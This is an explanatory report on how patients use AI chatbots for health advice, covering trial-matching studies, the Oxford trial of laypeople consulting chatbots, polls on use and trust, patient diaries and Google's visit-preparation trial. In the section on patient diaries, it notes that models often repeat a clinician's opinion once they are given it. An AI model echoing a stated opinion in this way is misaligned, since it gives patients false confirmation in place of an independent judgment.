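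Even trained people struggle to find trials in registries. In *Cross sectional analysis of clinical trials search results for cancer patients* (Paunic, Rim and colleagues, 2025), three trial navigators, whose job is to find trials for patients, searched on behalf of 18 Canadian cancer patients in 2022. They found 247 suitable trials but missed 140 of them (57%) in their first search of ClinicalTrials.gov, although all 140 were listed there. Searching for "GBM" gave different results from searching for "glioblastoma multiforme", the same brain cancer. The team sometimes learned that a trial had closed only after referring a patient to it.

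The registries may have improved since then. An LLM can also try several names for a disease, and software can flag an entry whose completion date has passed. TrialGPT 2.0 refreshes its trial lists every week in the clinics that use it, but this doesn't help if a hospital hasn't reported that its site is full, so a patient still has to ask the trial's staff whether there is room.

### Patients who search for themselves

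Clinicians or researchers ran the matching in all of these studies. The closest to a test with patients is *Recommending Clinical Trials for Online Patient Cases using Artificial Intelligence* (Chan, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran the original TrialGPT on 25 Reddit posts about people's health and 25 published case reports. On average, the people described appeared eligible for 76% of TrialGPT's top ten trials, compared with 30% of those from a keyword search. TrialGPT's top ten included a trial that could benefit the person for 68% of the Reddit posts, compared with 52% for the keyword search.

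The people who wrote the posts did not use TrialGPT. Two researchers judged eligibility from the text alone, so a condition that someone left out could have changed the result. The team also wrote to doctors and trial organizers about the most promising matches from the case reports. The few who replied were positive, but the study did not measure whether anyone joined a trial.

No published study appears to have tracked whether patients who used a chatbot to look for a trial found a suitable one or joined it. Fang and colleagues did not measure enrollment either. Some evidence exists for tools that clinicians use. *From matching to facilitation* reports that MatchMiner, software at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute that matches patients to trials by their tumors' mutations and other clinical data, has supported more than 400 enrollments.

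The same article argues that matching accuracy is no longer the main obstacle, since fewer than 5% of adults with cancer join a trial, a share that has barely changed in two decades. Patients may live too far away, be unable to afford the travel or not want an experimental treatment, and a better list of trials would not solve those problems. But finding a trial is still the obstacle for some patients. The Chicago specialists' usual search found no suitable trial for 10 patients who had one.

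## How well people and models do together

A man who feels burning in his chest when he climbs stairs can get good advice from a chatbot only if he mentions the stairs. He then has to draw the right conclusion from a reply that may list several possible causes. Most of the tests described so far skip both steps, because researchers write the question and judge the answer themselves. Bean and colleagues included both in their Oxford trial, which ran from August to October 2024.

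### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed what each patient should do, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) mentions two of the scenarios, one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out and the other about a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath.

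Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history. It included irrelevant facts, so participants had to decide what to mention.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used an LLM: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home. Most chose a search engine or a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 responses, in which participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. A response counted as correct on conditions if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

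Given the full scenarios and the same questions, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were significantly higher, at 1.76 times those of the LLM users. If a third of the LLM users' responses were correct, about 47% of the control group's would be. The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

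Chatbot users did no better than people using Google at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming the condition. News coverage often described the chatbots simply as no better than Google, as in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story.

The four groups together chose the right action 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and the LLM users did not differ significantly from the control group. Every group tended to underestimate the urgency. The models could help less here, because they chose the right action in only 56.3% of cases even with the full scenario. The review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* found a similarly small gap in earlier studies between LLMs (58–76% accurate) and laypeople (47–62%).

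### Where the right answers were lost

The loss was much larger for conditions, and the conversations show roughly where it happened.

| Relevant condition named by | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final response | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

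With GPT-4o, 29 percentage points of the drop occurred because the model never mentioned a relevant condition during the conversation. At least another 31 occurred because participants didn't name a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. So when GPT-4o had mentioned a relevant condition, participants named one at most about half the time.

The scoring may account for part of the drop. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that listed more would have had more chances to match the doctors' list. The comparison with the control group is more reliable, since both groups were people answering the same questions.

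To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. According to The Star, one participant with the gallstones scenario described severe stomach pains that lasted an hour but left out where the pain was and how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

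Some participants asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invite an answer mostly about stress. The models sometimes narrowed the conversation too. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a participant's message, though they were not central to the case. In two conversations, the model's first suggestions were right, but it added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. Another model recommended that someone in Britain call both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

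Andrew Bean, who led the study, told The New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences". Two participants had the same scenario, in which the patient had bleeding around the brain. One told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark room. The other wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room.

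The researchers treat this as inconsistency, but the word "suddenly" matters. A sudden, extremely severe headache is the classic sign of this kind of bleeding, so the first participant had left out the fact a doctor would most want to know. The reply was still bad, because a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be signs of meningitis, and GPT-4o could have asked how the headache began.

Newer models may be less sensitive to wording when the facts stay the same. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, with 115,200 requests and found that patients' phrasing did not change the diagnosis. But each request included a history of the illness, so the result doesn't show what happens when a patient leaves something out.

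Participants also ignored correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their final responses, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. This is understandable, because people who could tell which of two plausible conditions fits their symptoms would have less need of a chatbot.

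Some participants managed better, steering the conversation away from the model's mistakes. One appeared to hold back a few facts to test the model's suggestions against them later.

The team has published the 1,800 conversations, but researchers who read them won't always agree on what they find. When two people rated some of the longest conversations for *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), one interpreted a model's failure to reply as a technical fault and the other as hostility.

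In a German trial reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 600 people read a description of symptoms that a real patient had written. They chose one of three levels of urgency, saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada Health, a symptom checker, and then chose again. Those shown ChatGPT's advice saw its answer to the complete description rather than chatting with it, so participants couldn't leave out details.

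| Share choosing the right urgency | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada Health | 53.2% | 64.5% |

ChatGPT's advice may have been little better than the participants' own judgment, in which case following it would not have helped them. The researchers had picked Ada for its accuracy, and it had solved 19 of the 27 cases. The result therefore doesn't establish that people can't use a chatbot's advice even when the chatbot has all the facts, but it does show that laypeople can benefit from automated advice. In separate interviews with 24 people who used one of the two tools, some said that too much information had overwhelmed them.

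### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers could not have predicted these results from the usual tests. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, that mentioned the same conditions as their scenarios. The models typically scored above 60%, roughly the passing mark for a human. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. Exam questions can't measure either of the two losses, because nobody has to describe symptoms or interpret a reply when a model takes an exam.

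The team replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told it to play a patient without medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations. Even though the simulated patients also had to hold a conversation, they named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. They chose the right action in 57.3%.

Simulated patients also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another for choice of action, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher, depending on the model. For identifying conditions, there was no relationship between the simulated patients' scores and people's scores.

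One reason is that the simulated patients behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did. Real people given the same scenario mentioned different symptoms, asked different questions and drew different conclusions. Amazon's PatientAgentBench and the test of Verily's assistant both used simulated patients, so their results may also be better than real users would get.

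However, the simulated patients were much worse at naming conditions than models that had the full scenario, and boredom or carelessness can't explain the gap. Some of the loss in accuracy therefore seems to come from splitting the task between one party that has the facts and another that has the medical knowledge.

### Old models and invented symptoms

OpenAI told The New York Times that it had since withdrawn the model used in the trial and that its current models were significantly better at answering health questions. It also said they were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question, but this is hard to interpret without the starting rate.

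More medical knowledge would not have helped the old models much in identifying conditions, since they already named a relevant one in about 95% of cases when they had the facts. Asking better questions could have helped more. In the SymptomAI study, chatbots that interviewed people about their symptoms were more accurate than one that let the user lead. Breda and colleagues later had newer Gemini models diagnose from the same transcripts, but this could not show what questions those models would have asked.

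Recent models still tend to give advice before they ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) used four cases, written by doctors, that each open with a short, harmless-sounding message. In July 2026 the team tested three models on these cases, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

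One patient wrote that they were throwing up and thought it might be food poisoning. None of the three models' first replies included a question about long-term illnesses or medications. The patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, so the vomiting could have been a sign of ketoacidosis. When the team tried a similar message in the consumer version of ChatGPT, the reply did include a question about major medical conditions, but only after a long passage about fluids, toast and rice that a sick person might not finish.

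When the models were told to ask questions first, the early home-care advice disappeared from all 12 replies. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medications straight away. This was a small demonstration that ran each case once per model and condition, with no real users.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, a study at Mass General Brigham, found a similar weakness at the start of a case. Models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. The researchers had turned off optional reasoning and web search, so today's products may do better.

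The closest thing to a replication with newer models is a Chinese trial with 6,360 adults, which ran from April to July 2025. According to its registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, each participant read one of 48 cases, guessed the cause and the urgency, and then guessed again after using either DeepSeek or a search engine. Comparing the two guesses can show whether the tool corrected people or misled them. The entry gives no results.

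Another objection is that the Oxford participants were acting. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network that evaluates AI, told The New York Times that people might behave differently when asking about their own health. Someone in pain has more reason to describe it fully and can answer questions the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether it hurts to press on the spot. But the participants had all the important facts in writing, which real patients don't. The control group worked from the same scenarios, so acting alone doesn't explain why the chatbots gave people no advantage. The chatbots might help more with rare conditions, which people are less likely to recognize or find by searching.

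Studies suggest that people also leave things out when they ask about their own health. Sayres, Hao and colleagues ran four studies with 163 people for *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) and found that a chatbot often had to ask for details that people didn't volunteer or know to share. Participants rated a chatbot that asked for these details as more helpful than an ordinary one. Structured agents also did better than a minimally prompted chatbot in Google's *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026). These studies compare one chatbot with another, so they can't show whether people would have done as well with a search engine.

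### What a connected record could repair

None of the Oxford participants had a medical record connected to the chatbot. Each scenario included a medical history, which participants could pass on or leave out. A connected record would have supplied that history automatically, but not the symptoms.

This table covers the four cases from July 2026 and sorts the facts that emerged later in each conversation by whether a reasonably complete record would contain them.

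| Opening complaint | Probably in the record | Only the patient can say |
|---|---|---|
| Vomiting | Diabetes treated with insulin | Skipped insulin, stomach pain, strange breathing |
| Sore leg | Hormonal contraception | Swelling in one calf, a long journey |
| Stomach pain | Age 60 | Sudden pain high in the abdomen, a plan to drink alcohol and sleep |
| Chest pain | Age 25 | Stabbing pain on the left that is worse with breathing |

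In the first two cases, the record contains a fact that makes a dangerous cause more likely and that the patient might not think to mention. That fact could also help the chatbot ask a better question. If the medication list includes insulin, the chatbot can ask whether the patient has missed a dose. If it includes a contraceptive that raises the risk of clots, the chatbot can ask about swelling and recent travel. Current chatbots may not do this reliably, because models often miss relevant facts in long records.

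In the other two cases, the record adds little beyond the patient's age. Connected devices could supply some of the missing information, such as a rising glucose level or a fast pulse, but no watch can detect a stiff neck or where a pain is. The details omitted from the gallstones and headache conversations were all things a watch can't detect.

A record would help even less with the second loss, when people ignore or misunderstand a correct answer. On the generous assumption that a record could replace everything participants left out, GPT-4o might have mentioned a relevant condition in 94.7% of conversations, as often as it did with the full scenario. If participants had still turned no more than 53% of those correct suggestions into correct responses, as in the trial, they would have been right at most 50% of the time, about the same as the estimate for the control group.

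Access to a patient's record might make a chatbot's reply easier to use. Advice to call the obstetrician because of a threatened miscarriage is harder to overlook than a general list of causes of dizziness. The people Kopka and colleagues interviewed criticized generic answers and relied more on those that seemed personal. But an answer based on an outdated medication list also seems personal, so people could be more likely to accept its mistakes.

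The Oxford trial could be repeated with half of the chatbots automatically given the patient's history, while participants still describe the symptoms. This would measure how much a record reduces the first loss. Running such a trial with a real consumer product is harder. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), by researchers who tried to test such products independently, lists the difficulty of simulating a user's profile and the products' instability over time among the main barriers.

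## How many patients use these tools and whether they follow the advice

The Oxford participants chose what to do about invented symptoms, so a bad choice could not harm their health. Whether chatbots help or harm real patients depends on how many people ask them about their health and what those people do next. A woman may ask ChatGPT about a lump, believe its advice to see a doctor, intend to book an appointment and never book one. Most published figures cover only how many people ask. Fewer cover what people do afterwards, and most of those rely on people's own accounts.

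### How many people ask

In July 2026, OpenAI said that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's January count as about 230 million. OpenAI's examples range from understanding a lab result to building a healthier routine, so the total includes many people who aren't ill.

Polls give a clearer picture for the United States. KFF, a nonprofit that studies health policy, asked 1,343 adults about AI for its *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026), and asked 2,480 adults a different question in May. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports on a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* has the most recent figures, from 3,488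 adults.

| Poll | Dates | Who counts as a user | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | October–December 2025 | Has used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF | February–March 2026 | Used AI for physical or mental health in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | Uses AI for health at least monthly | 29% |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | Ever uses chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

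The rise from 25% to 34% doesn't prove that use grew, because a list of eight reasons may remind people of uses they would otherwise forget. KFF's monthly figure is better evidence of growth, since it was only 17% in June 2024. All these polls may also miss people who read an AI summary above their search results without thinking of it as using AI.

In KFF's March poll, 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year, so chatbots have not replaced doctors as a source of information. About 16% had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor, and Pew found 15%. A chatbot's mistakes about urgency could affect these people most directly.

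### What people ask about

Chat logs record what people typed, so they don't depend on memory. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January 2026. An LLM summarized the conversations and sorted them by purpose. More than 40% were requests for general information, and nearly one in five were about personal symptoms, test results or conditions. The share of personal questions may be higher, because someone who asks a general question about a diabetes drug's side effects may be taking it.

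One in seven of the questions about symptoms and conditions concerned someone other than the user, such as a child or an aging parent. If a mother asks about her son's fever, a chatbot linked to her own medical record has the wrong patient's history and could mix her medications into its advice about him.

Personal questions became more common in the evening and at night, when it is hardest to reach a doctor. The logs cover only the conversations, so Costa-Gomes and colleagues could not see whether anyone went to a clinic afterwards or made a better decision.

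Real users also have some of the habits that caused problems in the Oxford trial. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025), a study of 11,000 conversations, found people leaving out relevant context and asking leading questions that invite agreement.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examines the entire ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 8% of their conversations (15,555) concerned health. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the safety of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7. About one in five health conversations contained an answer that scored 3 or lower, the study's threshold for high risk.

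When Gemini also received what each user had revealed in earlier chats, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Advice to fast, for example, may be harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. This supports giving chatbots more of a person's history, provided they use it.

These rates are uncertain because no clinician scored the answers. Each conversation also received the score of its worst answer, so longer conversations had more chances to fail. One of the researchers read a sample and found a specific fault in all 128 conversations that Gemini had flagged, but a doctor might consider some of those faults minor. The scores measure the quality of the advice, and the logs don't record how many people followed it.

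### How many have connected their records

None of these figures is the number of people who have connected their medical records. OpenAI's July announcement includes the number of people who ask about health but not the number who have linked a patient portal or Apple Health, and no other company appears to have published such a figure.

The closest substitute is the number of people who give a chatbot their medical information themselves. In KFF's March poll, 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded information such as test results or doctor's notes. That is 13% of all adults and 19% of those under 30. But uploading one lab report differs from connecting a whole record, and KFF ran the poll more than four months before OpenAI opened its health tool to the wider US public.

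Attitudes to privacy are a poor predictor of how many people will connect their records. In KFF's poll, 65% of people who had given a chatbot medical information said they were concerned about the privacy of that information. Pew asked people who use chatbots for health how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information. About 29% said extremely or very comfortable, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable.

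The number of people who have access to a tool is a poor measure of how many use it. In June 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a randomized experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in which some patients received a link to a free chatbot when they booked an appointment. Patients used it before only 998 of 5,828 visits, or 17%. Many of the patients were farmers with little experience of AI, so use might be higher elsewhere.

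### Trust in doubtful answers

KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information. In Gallup's poll, 33% of recent users trusted it, 34% distrusted it and 33% neither trusted nor distrusted it. Wording probably explains much of the gap, because Gallup offered a neutral answer.

People's trust is more dangerous if they can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell the difference, using 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer questions from the public. GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT, answered the same questions, and four physicians rated its answers for accuracy. The team selected 30 answers by HealthTap's doctors, 30 AI answers with high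 accuracy ratings and 30 with low ones.

One experiment had three groups of about 100 people, and each person read ten of the questions, each with an answer. The first group guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and was right about half the time, no better than chance. The second group rated the answers without knowing who had written them.

| Readers' ratings | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
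|---|---|---|---|
| Share who considered the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Tendency to follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Tendency to seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Readers rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

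"Low accuracy" covers more than false answers. Four physicians rated whether each answer was accurate with a "yes", "maybe" or "no", and an answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" counted as low accuracy. They also knew that an AI had written the answers, which may have made them harsher. Six other physicians rated answers from the AI and from doctors without knowing the source, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original four, who did know, rated the AI's answers much lower than the doctors'.

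The experiment is therefore good evidence that laypeople don't notice problems that make physicians hesitate, but weaker evidence that they readily trust dangerous advice. The answers also averaged only about 40 words, and current chatbots write much more, which gives readers more to check.

In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. People trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. The doctor label did not increase trust in the low-accuracy answers.

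### Intentions and behavior

That study's ratings for following the advice are its least reliable guide to real life, because readers only imagined being the patient who had asked the question. They had no symptoms that could get worse and didn't have to pay for an appointment or take a day off work.

In a survey after their visit, patients in the Sichuan hospital experiment who had been able to use the chatbot reported weaker intentions to follow their doctor's recommendations than other patients did. But hospital records showed no material difference between the two groups in whether they attended appointments, bought their medications or completed their tests. The experiment looked at whether patients followed the doctor's advice rather than the chatbot's.

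The gap between what patients said and what they did may be smaller than this suggests. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those with access to the chatbot were less likely to answer. The records could also fail to show a real effect, because so few patients used the chatbot. If using it made patients 10 percentage points less likely to buy their medications, the groups with and without access would differ by less than 2 points.

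Chen and colleagues also cite research by Luettgau and others in which a large majority of users followed personal advice from chatbots, even when the stakes were high. People may well follow a chatbot's advice more often than the Sichuan records suggest, particularly when no doctor is about to give them different advice.

### Four weeks of patients' diaries

In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed 25 patients in China who expected several medical visits within a month. Their conditions included kidney stones, a broken leg and thyroid cancer. For four weeks, the patients recorded when and why they consulted an LLM or a clinician, and how each consultation affected their decisions. They could use any LLM, and the researchers interviewed them at the end.

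The patients wrote 587 entries about consultations. They had consulted only an LLM in 478 entries, both an LLM and a clinician in 80, and only a clinician in 29.

Before a visit, patients asked chatbots what their symptoms meant and whether they needed care. One woman asked two chatbots about an inflamed ear, and when both called it serious and recommended an examination, she immediately decided to go to the hospital. Fourteen of the 25 patients asked which hospital or department to choose, an important question in China because patients there usually book specialists themselves.

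Patients also used LLMs to prepare for appointments. Eighteen said an LLM had helped them describe their symptoms more clearly. Others learned what documents to bring or arrived with a list of questions. The woman with the ear problem suggested to her doctor that she had a middle ear infection. The doctor asked whether she was sure she had heard a popping sound and, when she said yes, examined her again and confirmed the infection.

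That preparation helped her, but it could mislead a doctor in another case. A patient who has just read a list of typical symptoms may start to notice them, or describe a vague sensation in the list's words. Her doctor looked in her ear, but many complaints can't be checked so simply.

After a visit, patients often asked an LLM about what the doctor had said. If the LLM's answer matched, they felt more confident and followed the doctor's advice. If not, they weighed one against the other and sometimes challenged the doctor. For example, a doctor recommended red-light and ozone therapy to a woman with vaginitis. According to the LLM's answer, one seven-day round was enough and more could damage the tissue. She decided to have only one round that month, and the doctor accepted this when they discussed it at her next visit.

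Another woman's doctor told her she had to schedule surgery that day or lose the bed. She wanted time to discuss it with the LLM and her family first, and said she felt in control. Such a delay could spare a patient an unnecessary operation or postpone a necessary one.

An LLM's agreement with a doctor is also weaker confirmation than patients may think, because models often repeat a clinician's opinion after being given it.

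Between visits, nearly all the patients asked LLMs about diet and daily habits. A woman recovering from surgery for an ectopic pregnancy consulted an LLM every day, partly to learn which symptoms were normal and which meant she should see a doctor. Another read in an LLM's answer that harmless changes last a day or two, while changes that last more than three days and come with abdominal pain suggest disease. She applied this rule and concluded that her own changes were harmless. The researchers deliberately did not correct the LLMs' advice, so the diaries record what patients did with it but not whether it was right.

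Some patients were dissatisfied. One complained that the LLM could not remember what she had asked the day before and often contradicted its earlier advice. An LLM with a longer memory and access to her medical records might have helped her. The woman with the ear problem wanted advice on caring for herself at home, but the LLM kept telling her to see a doctor.

The diaries are useful for understanding how patients act on advice, but not for estimating how often they do. Of the 25 participants, 21 were women. Their average age was 25, and all had used LLMs for health before. The researchers excluded ten other people whose entries were too brief or irrelevant. They paid $1.50 for each entry about a consultation and nothing for days without one, which may have encouraged participants to consult LLMs more often.

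The results on relations with doctors were less favorable in the Sichuan experiment. Patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied with their visits and found communication less smooth. Their doctors found them easier to talk to and thought they described their symptoms more clearly, but also considered them less willing to follow advice. Some of these differences were statistically uncertain. A well-prepared patient may explain a problem clearly and still be disappointed by a nine-minute appointment, which could explain why patients and doctors rated communication differently.

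### Skipping or seeking care

West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* gives the most direct figure on patients replacing a doctor with AI. Of the 2,407 people who answered the poll question, 14% said information or advice from AI had led them not to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen".

Gallup projects this to about 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with its other results. If 25% of the roughly 270 million US adults have ever used AI for health, 14% of them would be about 9 million. To reach 14 million, about 100 million people would have to be recent users. The two questions may have covered different uses. For example, people who had asked about nutrition or read an AI summary in a search may not have thought of that as using AI for healthcare advice.

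The 14% still measures reported behavior, which makes it more informative than a question about trust. But people can't always know what they would have done without AI, and skipping a visit isn't necessarily a mistake. The poll counts someone who learned that a cold would pass without treatment the same way as someone who ignored an early sign of cancer. Separately, 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe, a figure that leaves out any unsafe advice they didn't recognize.

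AI may also lead people to seek care. In the same poll, 22% said it had helped them identify a health problem earlier, and 46% said it had made them more confident when talking to a provider. Raynes and Maese don't report how many people saw a provider only because AI had advised it, so the poll can't show whether AI reduces or increases visits overall.

KFF asked a broader question, and 58% of people who had used AI for physical health said they had later followed up with a doctor or another provider. Among those who had used it for mental health, 42% said they had followed up with a professional. Some of the people who followed up would have gone anyway, and many of the others may have had questions that didn't need a doctor.

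Young adults who asked AI about their health were less likely to see a doctor afterward. Among all adults under 30, 36% had asked AI about their physical health and 21% had asked without later seeing a doctor, which is more than half of those who asked. Young adults are generally healthier than older people, so they may have had less need to see a doctor, but they also more often lack a regular one.

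### Income, insurance and health literacy

Pew found that chatbot use for health was more common among people with high incomes (48%) than among those with low incomes (28%), and among college graduates (44%) than among people with no more than a high school education (23%). In KFF's May poll, monthly use was about three in ten across income and education groups. The polls asked different questions, and the size of the gap is still unclear.

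In Gallup's poll, 32% of recent users with household incomes below $24,000 had used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of at least $180,000. KFF found that uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to use AI for mental health advice (30% vs. 14%), but not more likely to use it for physical health advice. Uninsured people tend to be younger, which may explain part of the difference.

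Someone who can't afford a doctor may otherwise have only a search engine or no advice at all, so they could benefit from a chatbot that performs worse than a doctor. But they are less able to get its mistakes corrected, and advice to see a doctor doesn't solve their problem.

None of these polls measured health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information. The closest evidence is a May KFF poll in which 56% of adults said they were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether health information from chatbots was true. The share was higher among college graduates and people with high incomes, and it reached 69% among people who used AI for health every month. But this confidence may not reflect ability. When Shekar and colleagues asked people to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, those who guessed wrong were about as confident as those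 who guessed right.

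## Measured effects on care and recorded harms

Researchers can measure a chatbot's effects on patients' feelings, their behavior, the care they receive and their health. For example, a man with high blood pressure who uses a chatbot before his yearly checkup may feel better prepared and mention a side effect he would otherwise have kept quiet about. His doctor may then switch him to another drug, and his blood pressure may be lower a year later. But an effect at one step doesn't guarantee an effect at the next, since he could feel well prepared and still forget to mention the side effect. Feelings are the easiest to measure, and there is less evidence for each later step.

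### Google's trial of visit preparation

In October 2026, Google researchers published *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, which tested whether a chatbot that follows a set procedure prepares people for a doctor's visit better than an ordinary chatbot does. The trial ran from November 2025 to May 2026 in the app now called Google Health. The researchers randomly assigned 5,960 US adults to a control chatbot or to one of two versions of a preparation agent, one of which gave shorter answers. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash and looked the same to users, differing only in their hidden instructions.

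The control chatbot could answer health questions as usual and kept a running summary for the visit, but it could not diagnose or recommend treatment. The agent had the same restrictions and a ten-step procedure. It asked what kind of doctor the person was seeing and why, explained what would probably happen, and helped choose the most important questions. It also raised things people often think of only afterwards, such as what to do if a treatment doesn't work. The two versions did about equally well, so the researchers combined their results.

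Users filled in a survey right after the chat. Three primary care doctors, who did not know how the study was designed, rated a sample of completed conversations. A rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 counts as positive, but the doctors' ratings of a conversation count as positive only if every relevant part of it scored 4 or 5.

| Share of conversations with a positive rating | Rated by | Control chatbot | Preparation agent |
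|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared for the visit | Users | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Confident about what to ask | Users | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Satisfied with the tool | Users | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Comprehensive preparation | Doctors | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Fits the patient's situation | Doctors | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Medically safe | Doctors | 96.4% | 93.7% |

Every difference except the one in safety was statistically significant. On safety, 12 of the agent's 189 conversations and 3 of the control's 83 had at least one part that a doctor rated 3 or lower. That gap could easily be due to chance, but a trial of this size could also miss a real difference in uncommon errors.

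Users' and doctors' ratings of the same conversations showed no significant correlation, so a user's satisfaction is not evidence of good advice. But the researchers tested only for a correlation stronger than 0.3, so a weaker one could still exist. The doctors also rated most conversations highly, and with so little variation in their ratings, a correlation is harder to detect.

The trial's main limitation is that it compared one chatbot with another. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot's instructions matter, but it doesn't show that a chatbot works better than a printed list of questions, which older research has found encourages patients to ask more.

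Only 1,656 of the 5,960 people assigned to a chatbot took part. The researchers then removed conversations that were empty, unrelated to health or ineligible for other reasons, which left 866 conversations from 802 people. They removed 63% of the control's conversations but only 54% of the agent's, so the remaining groups may have been less alike than random assignment would have made them. For example, 35% of the agent's remaining conversations were about a visit to a specialist, compared with 23% of the control's. The gains in preparedness, knowing what to ask and satisfaction mostly remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences.

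The trial is also weak evidence about connected chatbots, because the agents apparently worked only from what people typed. Their instructions were to ask users about their medications, allergies and past illnesses, and included nothing about medical records or watch data.

### What happened at the appointment

Two weeks after the chat, the researchers asked participants whether they had seen a doctor. They got answers for only 95 conversations, 59 of which had been followed by an appointment. Of the 46 people who had used the agent, 33 (72%) said they had raised the topics they prepared, compared with 9 (69%) of the 13 who had used the control. With so few people, the trial could have missed even a large effect on behavior. It did not measure whether raising those topics changed anyone's treatment.

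The Sichuan hospital experiment had much better data on behavior but found no material effect, perhaps because so few patients used the chatbot. The lower satisfaction among its patients does not necessarily contradict Google's result, because Google asked people how they felt before the appointment and the Sichuan researchers asked afterwards.

Evidence on the care people receive is thinner still, since the Boston clinic study of Google's diagnostic chatbot had no comparison group.

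### Coaching with data from a wristband

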